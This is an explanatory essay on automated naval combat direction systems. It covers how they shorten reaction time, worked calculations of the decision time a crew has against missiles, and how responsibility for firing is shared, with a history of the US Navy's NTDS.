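# How automated naval combat direction systems affect decision time and human responsibility for firing

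## What a combat direction system does

A combat direction system, which many navies call a combat management system, is the set of computers, displays and programs that a warship uses to track the aircraft, ships and missiles around it and direct its weapons. It combines reports from the ship's radars and other sensors with those from friendly ships and aircraft, keeps a running record of each object, and sends aiming data to missiles, guns and decoys. Simple versions only display information, while more automated ones rank threats, propose a weapon and, in some settings, fire it.

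The crew works the system from the operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information center. Chalmers (1998), in *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support*, described such a room aboard a Canadian frigate. Operators sit in teams, roughly one for each kind of warfare, under supervisors who report up the chain of command. The commanding officer is responsible for everything the ship does but normally delegates control to a chosen officer, usually the operations room officer. The captain, or someone the captain has authorized, therefore gives the order to fire, and the sailor at the weapon console carries it out. Between ships, the US Navy often uses "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgment unless his superior stops him.

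### From first echo to track

Suppose an aircraft climbs from behind a coastline and turns towards a frigate. The frigate's radar sends out pulses, and the aircraft reflects a little of their energy back. Software marks an echo as a detection when its strength exceeds the background noise by a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but small targets then go undetected until they are close. The software can detect targets unaided over open sea, but near land, hills and surf also return echoes, and a person may have to adjust the radar.

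One echo gives a position and little else. To calculate course and speed, the system must identify which later echoes come from the same object. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, use the term correlation for this process of combining sensor readings over time into a track, the system's running record of one object. Modern systems do most of this work automatically. Operators start tracks by hand where the software tracks poorly, and they repair tracks that have split in two or jumped from one aircraft to another. On the Canadian frigates of the 1990s, according to Chalmers, operators still combined data from different sensors by hand.

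A track is precise when the errors in its position and motion are small. A missile needs a precise track to reach its target, but precision does not identify the target. A radar can locate an aircraft to within a few metres without showing the crew that it is an airliner.

### Identification, IFF and data links

The crew next has to work out what type of aircraft it is (classification) and whose side it is on (identification). The evidence includes its height, speed, manoeuvres, radar emissions, and whether it keeps to a published air lane. Chalmers lists the labels that a contact may pass through as evidence comes in: pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect, hostile. A machine can apply rules to a track and propose a label, and a person can accept it, change it, or look for more evidence. The crew might send the frigate's helicopter to look, ask another ship, or alter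 course and watch how the aircraft responds. These checks all take time that the crew may need to act.

The quickest check is identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship transmits a coded radio interrogation, and a transponder, a radio aboard the aircraft, replies automatically. Military sets can exchange encrypted codes, so a valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Airliners also carry transponders, but theirs answer only civil interrogations, giving an identity code and usually a height. Military aircraft can answer those too, so a civil reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is civilian.

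The lack of a valid reply is even less conclusive. Enemy aircraft will not reply correctly, but neither will a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed or whose crew loaded the wrong code, nor a light aircraft with no transponder. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile and give no valid reply, and 5 per cent of the other 980 also fail to give one. That makes 49 aircraft that are not hostile and 20 that are, so an aircraft that gives no valid reply is hostile about 29 times in 100. During an attack, more of the aircraft are hostile, so this probability rises. If the ship's own interrogator breaks down, however, the ship receives no replies at all, and the probability falls to 2 in 100, the hostile share of all the aircraft. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will greatly overestimate the chance that an aircraft is hostile.

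Ships can also recognise friends through a data link, a radio network over which the computers of ships and aircraft exchange tracks without anyone speaking. Link 16, which the United States and its allies use, carries positions, surveillance data, weapons coordination and air control information, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on a naval history blog, says that a fighter on the network automatically sends its data to operators' screens on every unit of the fleet. Since each participant reports its own position and identity, a ship should be able to recognise a friend before interrogating it.

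The weak point is matching data from other units with the ship's own. Chalmers notes that other units' data generally arrive later, which makes the two hard to pair. One aircraft can then appear as two tracks, only one of them labelled friendly. An aircraft that is missing from the link is not necessarily hostile, and neither is one that doesn't reply to IFF. Neutral aircraft never join the link, and friendly ones can drop off it.

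### From threat to launch

Suppose the aircraft gives no reply, appears on no link and keeps coming. Threat evaluation is the judgment of how dangerous it is, which is separate from whose it is. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that a hostile track need not be a direct threat; an enemy patrol aircraft flying away is one example. The machine can calculate how close the aircraft will pass and how soon, and rank it against every other track. It is much less able to judge intent. The officers have to weigh the day's warnings, the political situation and the rules of engagement (the orders that set when a crew may use force).

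Weapon assignment matches the ranked threats to ways of stopping them. The software can check which weapons can reach the aircraft, how many missiles remain and whether a more urgent target needs the same launcher. It can also check whether a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, which Chalmers gives as a reason to judge an engagement unwise. A person may accept the pairing, choose another weapon or turn on a jammer instead.

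The order to fire comes next. In the simplest arrangement, the captain or a delegate gives it aloud and an operator closes a switch. The crew can also give permission in advance by entering conditions under which the system proposes or carries out the engagement. The launch is almost entirely automated. The system loads target data into the missile, sets the launch time and steers the missile for at least part of its flight.

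The last step is assessment. The radar shows whether the target has broken up, slowed or flown on, and the system can propose a second shot. People can still intervene after some launches, because some missiles self-destruct on command. In US usage, the order "hold fire" means that crews must stop firing and, where technically possible, keep missiles already in the air from reaching the target.

Operators still set identification labels, question them and sometimes get them wrong. Indian Defence Review's claim that people remain only in command and sequencing in a modern naval combat system is therefore much too strong for identification, though it fairly describes the calculating steps.

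### Ten levels of automation

The usual yardstick for how much a machine does comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and manipulators, and set out ten levels between a person who does everything and a computer that does everything. Later writers usually word them roughly like this:

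| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the choice; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
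| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A system that only displays tracks is at level 1 for the decision to fire, even if producing the tracks took a lot of computing. A system that recommends a target and a weapon is at level 4. One that fires unless someone vetoes the shot is at level 6, and one that fires and then reports is at level 7.

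The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If a distracted officer fails to respond, the ship holds fire at level 5 but launches a missile at level 6. At level 7, the officer learns of the launch only afterward, when the most anyone can do is try to destroy the ship's own missile in flight.

A single level on Sheridan's scale rarely describes a whole ship, because the same system might form tracks at level 7, propose identities at level 4 and launch at level 5. Chalmers, who set out five modes for sharing work between operator and machine, from "silent/manual" to "independent", suggested that the division could vary with the type of decision and the situation. His middle mode, "cooperative", covers two very different protocols: the machine acts only if the operator first concurs (level 5), or it acts unless the operator vetoes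 (level 6).

De Greef and Arciszewski use ADVICE, CONSENT, VETO and SYSTEM for their own four levels. In their scheme, CONSENT means that the machine compares its picture of the situation with the operator's and signals the differences, not that it fires once a person agrees, as the name might suggest.

### Reaction time, decision time and last firing range

The value of a right of approval or veto is limited by the time someone has to use it. Reaction time is the time machines and crew spend detecting, tracking, passing data and preparing the weapon, excluding the judgment whether to fire. This is the time that automation most directly shortens.

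The last firing range is the target's distance at the last moment when a launch can still stop it far enough from the ship. It is well beyond the point where missile and target meet, because the target keeps closing while the missile flies. It also differs from a weapon's minimum range, inside which the weapon is useless. De Greef and Arciszewski note that in naval command the time left for an action can usually be expressed as a distance from the ship. Their example is an "identification safety range", the distance at which the machine starts to help if a track is still unidentified.

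Decision time is the time available for judgment between detecting an aircraft and the aircraft reaching the last range at which the ship can fire, minus reaction time. It is longer when radar detects the aircraft further out or software forms the track sooner, and shorter when the attacker flies faster or stays low and hidden until late. According to Chalmers, the crew must then choose between looking for more information to settle its doubts and acting while action is still feasible. The crew risks a missile hitting the ship if it hesitates, and killing people who posed no danger if it fires too soon.

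### Three kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for a shot that goes wrong can mean at least three things. Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome. Legal responsibility is being answerable under law, whether as an individual, a commander, a company or a state. Moral responsibility is deserving blame or praise.

Causal, legal and moral responsibility for firing can fall on different people. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a cruise missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty, and TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know it. The Navy later traced part of the trouble to software and found the same problem on other ships. Some of the causal responsibility therefore lies with whoever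 wrote and accepted that software. Legal responsibility for the engagement lies with the captain, because US Navy Regulations make a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship absolute, and the Navy's investigation held him responsible for a wrong decision to shoot. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a statement in which Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the carrier group. If moral blame belongs to those who could have seen the danger in time and had the power to act on it, he shares it, though he gave no order to fire.

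The division isn't exact, because the captain gave the order and so bears some of all three. A better machine might have given him more minutes to doubt the label on the track. It might also have ranked the target, chosen the weapon and left him only a key to press. Automation therefore raises two questions: does it give the crew more time to judge, and does the person who has that time still make the decision?

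## Calculating the time left to decide

A few distances and speeds are enough to estimate how long a crew has to judge a target and how much time a faster combat direction system would add. The calculation starts with the range at which the ship's radar first detects the target.

### Detection range

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile flying just above the waves stays out of sight until it is close. The radar horizon is the range at which it comes into view. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the formula, in kilometres for heights in metres:

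radar horizon = 4.124 × (√antenna height + √target height)

This worked example uses illustrative figures rather than those of a particular ship. For an antenna 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the horizon is 4.124 × (4.47 + 2.24), or 27.7 km. Raising the antenna to 30 m would add about 4 km. With the antenna at 20 m, an aircraft at 3,000 m comes over the horizon at 244 km, so the horizon rarely limits how long a crew can watch an airliner or a high-flying fighter.

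For a missile near the surface, the formula gives a best case for the ship's own radar, because the radar may miss a faint echo at first, and near land the launcher may be closer than the horizon. Whitely (2001) notes in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* that the US Navy's plans for coastal waters place ships within range of missiles from aircraft, submarines, other ships and launchers ashore. If the launcher is 15 km away, the ship cannot detect the missile beyond 15 km, however tall its mast. Chalmers adds that clutter and civilian traffic make identification harder in the same waters, where the crew may have the least time. An aircraft or another ship can help by reporting the missile before it crosses the ship's own horizon.

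### Last firing range and decision time

Call the nearest acceptable interception range R_k, the target's speed v_t and the speed of the ship's own missile, the interceptor, v_m. The interceptor needs R_k/v_m seconds to reach the interception point, and in that time the target covers v_t × R_k/v_m. The ship therefore has to launch while the target is still at or beyond this range:

last firing range = R_k × (1 + v_t/v_m)

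Dividing the distance between detection and that point by the target's speed gives the total time, and subtracting reaction time leaves the part available for judgment:

decision time = (detection range − last firing range)/v_t − reaction time

Suppose the crew wants to stop the missile at least 3 km away with an interceptor that flies at 900 m/s. Against a subsonic missile flying at 290 m/s, the crew must fire by the time the missile is 3 × (1 + 290/900), or about 4 km, away. The missile covers the distance from the horizon to that point in 82 s. A system with a 60 s reaction time leaves 22 s for judgment, and one with a 10 s reaction time leaves 72 s.

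Against a supersonic missile at 800 m/s, the last firing range grows to 5.7 km and the total time shrinks to about 27 s. The 60-second system cannot fire in time, even if the crew spends no time deciding. The 10-second system leaves the crew about 17 s to decide.

Extra detection range also gains less time against a faster missile. The additional 4 km from the taller mast gives the crew 14 s more against the subsonic missile but only 5 s more against the supersonic one. Cutting reaction time by a second gives them a full second more against either. Doubling the interceptor's speed gains less than 2 s because the interception is so close to the ship.

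These times are of the same order as published ones. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text, puts the time from detecting an anti-ship cruise missile to engaging it at less than a minute. Smith's tables, which assume a mast of 17 m, imply that an Exocet flying at 3 m takes about 79 s to reach the ship from the horizon. A BrahMos takes 39 s, and the version of the Sunburn that also flies at 3 m takes 24 s. The old Silkworm, which flies at 100 m, takes more than three and a half minutes.

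The choice of R_k matters more against aircraft. A crew may accept stopping a missile 3 km away, but if an aircraft can release its own missile at 20 km, the crew will want to stop the aircraft before it gets that close. Suppose the aircraft closes at 200 m/s and the crew first notices it at 80 km. With R_k at 20 km, the last firing range is about 24 km and the crew has four and a half minutes, minus reaction time. That is much longer than any sea-skimming missile allows, but the crew has to decide before the aircraft has done anything unmistakably hostile.

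### What a more precise track buys

Part of the reaction time goes into working out the target's course and speed. Suppose the radar fixes the target's position every T seconds with a typical error of σ metres, and the software fits a straight line through N fixes. The variance of the slope of such a line is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the fix times from their average. For evenly spaced fixes that sum is T²N(N² − 1)/12, so

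velocity variance = 12σ² / (T²N(N² − 1))

and the typical velocity error is the square root of this.

If a radar fixes the target's position every 4 s with an error of 100 m, the velocity error is 35 m/s after two fixes, which span 4 s, and 11 m/s after four, which span 12 s. If the position error is only 25 m, the velocity error is 9 m/s after two fixes. The more precise radar thus gives a slightly better velocity estimate after 4 s than the less precise one gives after 12 s.

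In the 8 s saved, the subsonic missile flies 2.3 km and the supersonic one 6.4 km. Cutting 8 s from the 60-second system's reaction time would raise the time left for judgment from 22 s to 30 s. A system could not react in 10 s if it had to wait 12 s for a usable track, so its speed depends partly on its precision. More frequent measurements are a poor substitute for precision. A radar with an error of 100 m that measured the target's position every second would still have a velocity error of 32 m/s after 4 s.

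A smaller velocity error helps the crew see where the target is going. Over 80 s of flight, a sideways error of 35 m/s shifts the predicted path by 2.8 km, which is too much for the crew to tell whether a missile is aimed at the ship or will pass wide. An error of 9 m/s shifts it by about 700 m. The formula assumes that the target flies straight and that errors in successive fixes are independent. If a missile weaves, the first assumption fails and the fitted line lags behind the missile's turns.

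Precise measurements of motion help with identification only where friendly, neutral and hostile objects move differently. An airliner at 230 m/s and a missile at 290 m/s are hard to tell apart when the velocity error is 35 m/s and easy when it is 9 m/s. But a friendly fighter and an enemy one can fly at the same height, course and speed. In the earlier invented example, an aircraft that gave no valid IFF reply was hostile 29 times in 100. If hostile and harmless aircraft fly alike, that probability stays the same even with no velocity error. Changing it requires other evidence, which takes time to gather.

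### Waiting and the second shot

An interceptor may miss, and a crew that fires early can see the result and fire again. Navies call this shoot-look-shoot. Suppose the ship needs L seconds after an interception to assess it and launch again. The second launch has to happen by the last firing range, so the first interception has to happen at least v_t × L further out, and the first interceptor needs time to get there. The latest range for the first of two shots is therefore:

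(1 + v_t/v_m) × (last firing range + v_t × L)

Smith allows 10 s between consecutive shots. With that value, the crew in the worked example has to fire its first shot at the subsonic missile by 9.1 km to keep a second in hand, and the missile gets there 64 s after detection. Repeating the step for three shots gives 15.8 km and 41 s. Subtracting reaction time leaves these amounts for judgment:

| Missile | Reaction time | Keeping three shots | Keeping two shots | Keeping one shot |
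|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 m/s | 60 s | none | 4 s | 22 s |
| 290 m/s | 10 s | 31 s | 54 s | 72 s |
| 800 m/s | 60 s | none | none | none |
| 800 m/s | 10 s | none | none | 17 s |

Against the supersonic missile, the chance of a second shot disappears about 2 s after the missile crosses the horizon. The 10-second system gets only one shot however little its crew deliberates, so in this example the crew can use all 17 s without giving up a second shot. Against the subsonic missile, the crew has to choose between more time and more shots, because each further shot it wants to keep leaves roughly 20 s less for judgment.

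*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) simulates a US cruiser's air-defence team. In the simulation, the ship fires two interceptors at a target and two more if both miss, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. If the hits are independent, the first pair stops 91 per cent of targets and both pairs together stop 99.2 per cent. A crew that waits too long to fire the second pair therefore raises a missile's chance of getting through from 0.8 to 9 per cent.

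The more likely the target is to be hostile, the harder it is to justify the risk of waiting. Suppose the crew considers killing harmless people exactly as bad as a hit on its own ship, and would fire at once if it didn't wait for further checks. If there is a 29% chance that the target is hostile, losing the second pair adds about 2.4 percentage points to the risk of a hit. But there is a 71% chance that firing would be a mistake, so the wait is worthwhile if further checks would expose more than about 3% of these mistakes. If the chance that the target is hostile is 90%, the checks would have to expose 74% of them. At 95%, even checks that exposed every mistake would not justify the wait.

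The geometry does not determine the probability that the target is hostile. If the crew overestimates that probability because it has not noticed that the IFF equipment has failed, the same calculation will favor firing. How bad a wrongful shot is compared with a hit on the ship is a moral judgment, which the geometry also cannot settle. A captain who considered a wrongful shot twice as bad would accept checks half as reliable.

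### Several targets at once

All these figures are for a single target. Computers can track many missiles in parallel, but an officer who judges them one at a time has to divide the decision time among them. Against subsonic missiles, the 10-second system leaves 72 s, which is enough for four arriving together if each judgment takes 15 s. The 60-second system leaves 22 s, which is enough for one. With eight missiles, even the 10-second system leaves only 9 s for each.

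A crew can save time by judging a group as a whole, which makes sense when eight similar tracks arrive from the same direction at the same speed. But the crew is then labelling each track partly by the tracks around it, and a friendly aircraft returning through the same area may be labelled as part of the raid. The launchers and guidance radars can also run out of capacity, and their limits differ between generations of systems.

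### Timeline models of warships

Engineers have built larger models on the same geometry. Smith used unclassified data to model a ship with defences like those of a US Arleigh Burke-class destroyer against 19 anti-ship missile variants. He gave each missile a constant average speed and let the ship fire whenever a target was in range. In his demonstration case, a missile at 700 km/h starts 100 km away, and the ship fires eight interceptors at it, one after another, before making a last attempt with a gun. The ship has to launch the first three interceptors before the missile crosses its 50 km radar horizon, so those shots would need tracking data from another ship or an aircraft.

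A ship gets fewer chances to shoot at a faster missile. Counting the gun, the ship in Smith's model gets six shots at the Sardine, which flies at Mach 0.9, and three at a version of the Sizzler that flies at Mach 2.5. But Smith assumes that the ship is ready for an attack and that it will correctly classify as a threat, track and engage any missile it detects. The 10 s he allows between shots includes no separate time to resolve doubt about a target's identity. The model is useful for counting opportunities to shoot, but it cannot count wrongful shots because it contains no harmless aircraft.

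*An Analysis of the Open Architecture Warfare System Domain Model* (Marshall, LeMay and colleagues, 2007) includes the human steps in the timeline. It simulates a US cruiser under attack by small boats, which are far slower than missiles but can attack from very close. In one scenario, eight armed personal watercraft approach in pairs from 3 km, and the cruiser has to stop them before they come within 500 m. In the other, about fifty craft of three sizes attack together.

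Command decisions against the eight watercraft took about 63 s in total, including 36 s to approve the plan of engagement and 11 s to evaluate the mission. Deciding whether a target was friendly, unknown or hostile took about 5 s, and assigning a weapon took less than 1 s. Marshall and colleagues then ran the simulation with the time for the main human steps cut by 30 per cent and, separately, with all command time set to zero. The table shows the share of 500 runs in which the cruiser stopped every boat.

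| Command time | Eight watercraft | About fifty craft |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, about 60 s | 48% | 0.4% |
| Human steps cut by 30%, about 45 s | 62% | 1.6% |
| None | 64.2% | 8.2% |

Against the eight watercraft, the 30 per cent cut brought nearly all the benefit of removing command time altogether, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. Against the fifty, at least one boat got through in more than nine runs out of ten even when decisions took no time. At that point the limits were the number of weapons, how fast they could fire and the distance available. Faster decisions still reduced the share of boats that got through from 13 to 4.9 per cent.

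The study is weaker evidence about where crews lose time. Marshall and colleagues drew the length of each step from a range around an assumed average, so the simulation can't confirm that approval takes 36 s aboard a real cruiser. Every boat in both scenarios was hostile, and the simulated crew never mistook a harmless boat for a hostile one. Under those assumptions, a shorter approval step can only help. The model leaves out the benefit of an officer using the 36 s to notice that a boat is a fishing vessel.

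Calfee and Rowe simulated the people more closely. Their program represents 11 members of an air-defence team, each with a queue of incoming messages. A simulated operator sorts the messages by priority, acts on one and passes reports or orders to the next person, so a delay at one console spreads to others. On the advice of experienced sailors, they also gave decision-makers a temperament. An "aggressive" one takes up to 10 s to decide, a "balanced" one up to 20 s and a "cautious" one up to 30 s, with every time up to the limit equally likely. The 10-second system leaves 17 s to decide about a supersonic missile, so the cautious officer would be too late 43 per cent of the time and the balanced one 15 per cent, even with no messages waiting.

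In 170 test runs of the simulation, skill and fatigue affected error rates much more than they affected speed. For the officer in charge of air defence for the whole group of ships, moving between the extremes of fatigue changed the time per task by 4 per cent and the error rate by 67 per cent. For skill, the changes were 2 and 63 per cent. If real crews behave similarly, an observer could barely tell a rested team from an exhausted one by timing them. These results partly reflect rules that Calfee and Rowe built into the simulation after interviewing five experts. Nine experts later rated the simulation's realism, and the effect of the commander's temperament got the lowest score, 4.33 out of 7.

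In the simulation, a contact's label can also change when its track does not. The simulation adds up points for course, speed, height, radar emissions, origin and IFF reply, then compares the total with a threshold that depends on the threat level. A total of 500 makes a contact "suspect" at the lowest threat level and "hostile" at the next one up. A better radar can make the inputs more accurate, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

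Simulations often model timing and identification separately. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, by Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, compares a model of how a team processes and passes on information with a model of how to infer what a track is. To find out whether faster reactions lead to fewer wrongful shots, a navy needs to model both together, in a scenario that includes harmless traffic.

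### How a crew might spend the saved seconds

Decision time is the longest a crew can wait, but the crew may fire sooner. With the 10-second system, the crew in the worked example can launch against the subsonic missile anywhere from 10 to 82 s after detection. It could use the 50 s gained over the 60-second system for another IFF interrogation or a radio call, or it could fire 50 s sooner and keep three shots available. A crew that always fires as soon as it can with the faster system will spend less time judging than a crew that uses all of its 22 s with the slower one.

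The published models mostly avoid this question through their assumptions. Smith assumes that the ship fires as many shots as possible, so any time saved goes into shooting. *Submarine Combat Systems Engineering Project Capstone Project* (Becker, Cookinham and colleagues, 2011) assumes that commanders will make correct decisions if they have a correct picture of the situation. That is reasonable for a study of computers and staffing, but it excludes cases where an officer sees an accurate display and draws the wrong conclusion under pressure.

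Some of the work can also be done before a target appears. In the opinion article *The Decision Advantage*, Gizzi, McDonnell and Garcia, who worked on US Navy command systems, argue that faster weapons leave less time to engage and therefore less time to decide. They propose software that continuously assesses which ships, sensors and weapons are fit and well placed to respond, so that recommendations are ready before an engagement starts. This could shorten planning across a fleet, but it would be less useful to a single crew unsure about an approaching aircraft, because most of the proposed assessments concern the condition of the navy's own forces.

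A navy may also take the savings as a smaller crew. Becker and colleagues estimated that more automation would let a submarine staff its combat system with 23 people instead of 48. Four operators would work each shift and be busy about a third of the time. Becker and colleagues expected these sailors to be better rested and more effective. But fewer people would be in the room to notice that a track had the wrong label.

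## Generations of systems compared

Navies began to automate combat direction after exercises in which crews who plotted by hand could not keep up with jet aircraft. Boslaugh, a retired US Navy captain, describes how that work began in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*. He helped run the project behind the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), the Navy's first digital combat direction system, so he had a stake in its success, but he records its failures in detail.

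### Plotting by hand

In the late 1940s, a radar operator read out the range and bearing of each echo, and another sailor marked it on a plot. Sailors wearing headsets stood behind a large sheet of clear plastic and wrote in mirror image so that officers on the other side could read the tracks. The sailors worked out each track's course and speed from successive marks and wrote its height, identity and track number beside it. The crew of each ship in a force watched one sector of the sky and reported its tracks to the other ships by voice radio.

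The Royal Navy tested this method in 1948 with jets that attacked from different directions and heights. Its crews could accurately plot about 12 raids (single aircraft or groups flying together) at once and assign fighters or guns to them. With more than 20 raids, the organisation broke down, and neither experience nor extra people helped.

In 1950 the US Navy ran similar exercises, planning the attacks in advance so that analysts could compare them with the ships' records. A quarter of the attackers never appeared in any ship's records, and crews assigned only about 75 per cent of the rest to a gun or a fighter. Out of every 100 attackers, 25 were never plotted and about 19 were plotted but not assigned, so about 44 went unengaged. Perfect plotting or perfect assignment alone would have cut that number only to about 25, so the crews needed help with both. Boslaugh takes the figures for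 both navies from a 1991 book about Aegis cruisers, and the US Navy kept its own results quiet at the time.

The limit was probably so low because operators could not update positions often enough to keep up with fast aircraft. In Australian ships, which still plotted by hand around 1970, an experienced operator could call out twelve contacts a minute. By a rough calculation, one such operator could update the positions of twelve raids once a minute, during which a jet at 500 knots flies about 15 km. With twenty raids, each update would take 100 seconds, and the jet would fly about 26 km. More ships could share the calling, but they then had more tracks to read to one another over the radio.

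### Analogue systems

The first successful machines helped crews aim missiles, but gave them less help in following the overall situation. Early missile ships carried a weapon direction system, usually with eight tracking channels. Each channel was an analogue computer, which represents numbers as voltages or as the positions of moving parts. An operator marked a target on the search radar several times, and the channel calculated its speed and predicted its path. A weapons officer then chose the target that looked most dangerous, and the system pointed a narrow-beam fire control radar at it. Once that radar locked on, another computer calculated when the target would come into range and recommended a time to fire.

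The Royal Navy used analogue technology for the whole air picture. It ordered the Comprehensive Display System in 1951 and began evaluating it aboard the carrier Victorious in 1957. An operator placed a cursor over an echo, and the system stored its position as a pair of voltages. Operators set switches to record its identity, rough height, the number of aircraft and whether a weapon was already engaging them. Other consoles could then show the track as a symbol over the live radar picture. The evaluators judged the system better than hand plotting, and the navy ordered five more.

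The British system could hold 96 tracks, eight times the number of raids hand plotters had managed. But an operator could update only about two tracks at a time, so keeping all 96 current would have taken about 48 operators. A later American design, the Electronic Data System, moved each symbol automatically between updates, which let one operator maintain up to eight tracks.

American engineers also tested a British set ashore. They confirmed that it improved the handling of radar data when it worked properly, but its moving parts were unreliable, its settings drifted with temperature and its measurements were not precise enough. The US Navy wanted a system that could handle about 200 tracks, and a British set with that capacity would have been too heavy and bulky for its ships.

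The Canadian navy had meanwhile begun testing a digital computer system, DATAR, aboard two minesweepers in August 1953. It could process 64 targets and send their details between ships by data link. Each computer contained 3,800 vacuum tubes, and overheating was a major problem. The project lost its funding after 1956.

### The Naval Tactical Data System at sea

NTDS used transistorised digital computers. Operators still found and marked the echoes, but programs calculated course and speed, exchanged tracks with other ships and recommended weapons. Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* recounts the trial at sea, which ran from October 1961 to April 1962 aboard the carrier Oriskany and the frigates King and Mahan. US Navy aircraft attacked in growing numbers until as many as 20 groups were coming in at once, about the number of raids that had defeated the British plotters in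 1948. Evaluators counted the aircraft the crews tracked, the simulated missile launches and the fighters that controllers guided into firing positions. They compared the totals with those of hand-plotting teams in earlier exercises.

Chandler Swallow, the officer in charge of the evaluation, concluded that NTDS was about ten times faster and more accurate than hand plotting when it worked. No attack had overwhelmed it except when a program failed, but programs failed at least once a day and sometimes three or four times. One faulty instruction, in a part of the program that rarely ran, set a clock to zero and stopped all three of Oriskany's computers. This happened several times during a mass attack, and programmers ashore took weeks to find the cause. The computers themselves ran for an average of 1,500 hours between failures, against a goal of 200.

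Swallow's factor of ten is an overall judgment, and Boslaugh gives no reaction times in seconds to support it. Swallow had worked in the Navy office that sponsored NTDS. The computers had no spare memory to record their own activity, so his team relied on notes, voice recorders, tapes of the data link and precision radars ashore. The hand-plotting teams had also faced different attacks on different days.

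The trial showed that sharing tracks between ships could create duplicates. Between navigational fixes, each ship estimated its position from its course and speed, and the error in this estimate grew during the day. When a ship sent a track to the others, this error shifted the track by miles. The other crews then saw an echo with no symbol on it and started a second track. The shore radars confirmed that the three ships sometimes held three separate tracks on one aircraft. An officer who trusted that picture could have wasted time and missiles on attackers that did not exist.

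A ship's radar could measure a target precisely, but the track it shared with other ships was only as accurate as the ship's knowledge of its own position. Programmers solved this problem with a routine called gridlock, in which ships measured one another's positions by radar and used the results to align their tracks.

Senior officers who visited the ships were uneasy about threat evaluation and weapon assignment. They told Swallow they felt they were surrendering their judgment to a machine. He came to think that the speed bothered them, because the recommendation appeared before they had lifted a finger from the button, and that they would have been more comfortable with a slower computer. A delay would not have improved the advice, but it might have given an officer time to form his own view first. Swallow reminded the visitors that these were recommendations and they could add information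 and ask again.

### Moving the firing key

In the first NTDS ships, a dangerous target had to pass from NTDS to the separate weapon direction system before anyone could fire at it. The weapon direction system had its own consoles for entering tracks, an operator who assigned targets to fire control radars, and an engagement controller who loaded the launchers and fired the missiles. Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* describes how the project's officers began to question this duplication in early 1960.

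Joseph Stoutenburgh, one of those officers, proposed in May 1960 that NTDS take over the job. Two NTDS consoles, a weapons control panel and a data converter would replace five consoles, six refrigerator-sized cabinets and an older converter. Each ship would carry about three tonnes less equipment high in its hull and need two fewer people at battle stations. The Navy board that chose ships' equipment agreed, provided the new program fitted into the existing computers.

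The move was also meant to shorten reaction time, because target data would reach the fire control system without passing through a second set of consoles. Boslaugh suggests a saving of "a few seconds" but reports no measurement. The crew could have used those seconds for judgment or fired sooner.

The frigate Wainwright, which entered service in January 1966, was the first ship with the new arrangement. Her crew scored six kills with Terrier missiles during three months of trials that began in June. The engagement controller now sat at an NTDS console and used the panel beside it to choose the missile, load the launcher and fire. The firing key had moved to NTDS equipment, but a person still had to operate it, so firing stayed at or below level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

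In 1962 several officers who were about to command new missile frigates visited the NTDS project office and said that no computer was going to tell them what to do. They insisted especially that it would not fire their nuclear-armed missiles, and said they would go to sea with the system switched off. The project officers replied that NTDS was an aid to judgment and would never fire on its own. Boslaugh, a member of the project, estimates in *Legacy of NTDS* that 19 out of 20 naval officers opposed the system, mainly because they feared taking orders from an electronic brain. This estimate is his impression, and he cites no survey.

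The captains objected partly because a captain is responsible for every shot his ship fires. With NTDS, he might have to answer for a shot based on calculations he had not followed. The promise that the computer would never fire addressed the danger of an unordered launch, but it was less help to an officer who could reject a recommendation and had only seconds to find a reason to do so.

The Bureau of Naval Weapons, which had always been responsible for directing weapons, opposed moving the key itself. Many engineers also doubted that the new program would fit in the already full computers. Some of the bureau's officers demanded that Joseph Randolph, who worked out the details, promise in writing to resign his commission if he failed. He sent the letter and never had to resign. But computing power ran short again, and by the end of 1976 Wainwright's weapon direction program had moved from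 the overloaded NTDS computers to a separate one.

### Automatic detection and tracking

Crews could not get much faster while people had to find and mark each echo. Search radars also had many settings that helped in some conditions and hid targets in others, and even skilled operators often chose among them by trial and error. In spring 1973, engineers tested automatic detection and tracking with a single radar aboard the destroyer Somers. The idea worked, but they concluded that a useful system would have to combine all the ship's search radars and control false alarms better.

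The next system, SYS-1, merged data from three radars into one track file. Frekko's *TERRIER/TARTAR* describes the tests on land and aboard ship that prepared it to do this. After trials at sea in 1978, its developers reported that it found a larger share of targets, followed them more consistently and accurately, and shortened the reaction time of the ship's weapons. These results are stronger evidence than a design claim, but they come from the laboratory that invented the system.

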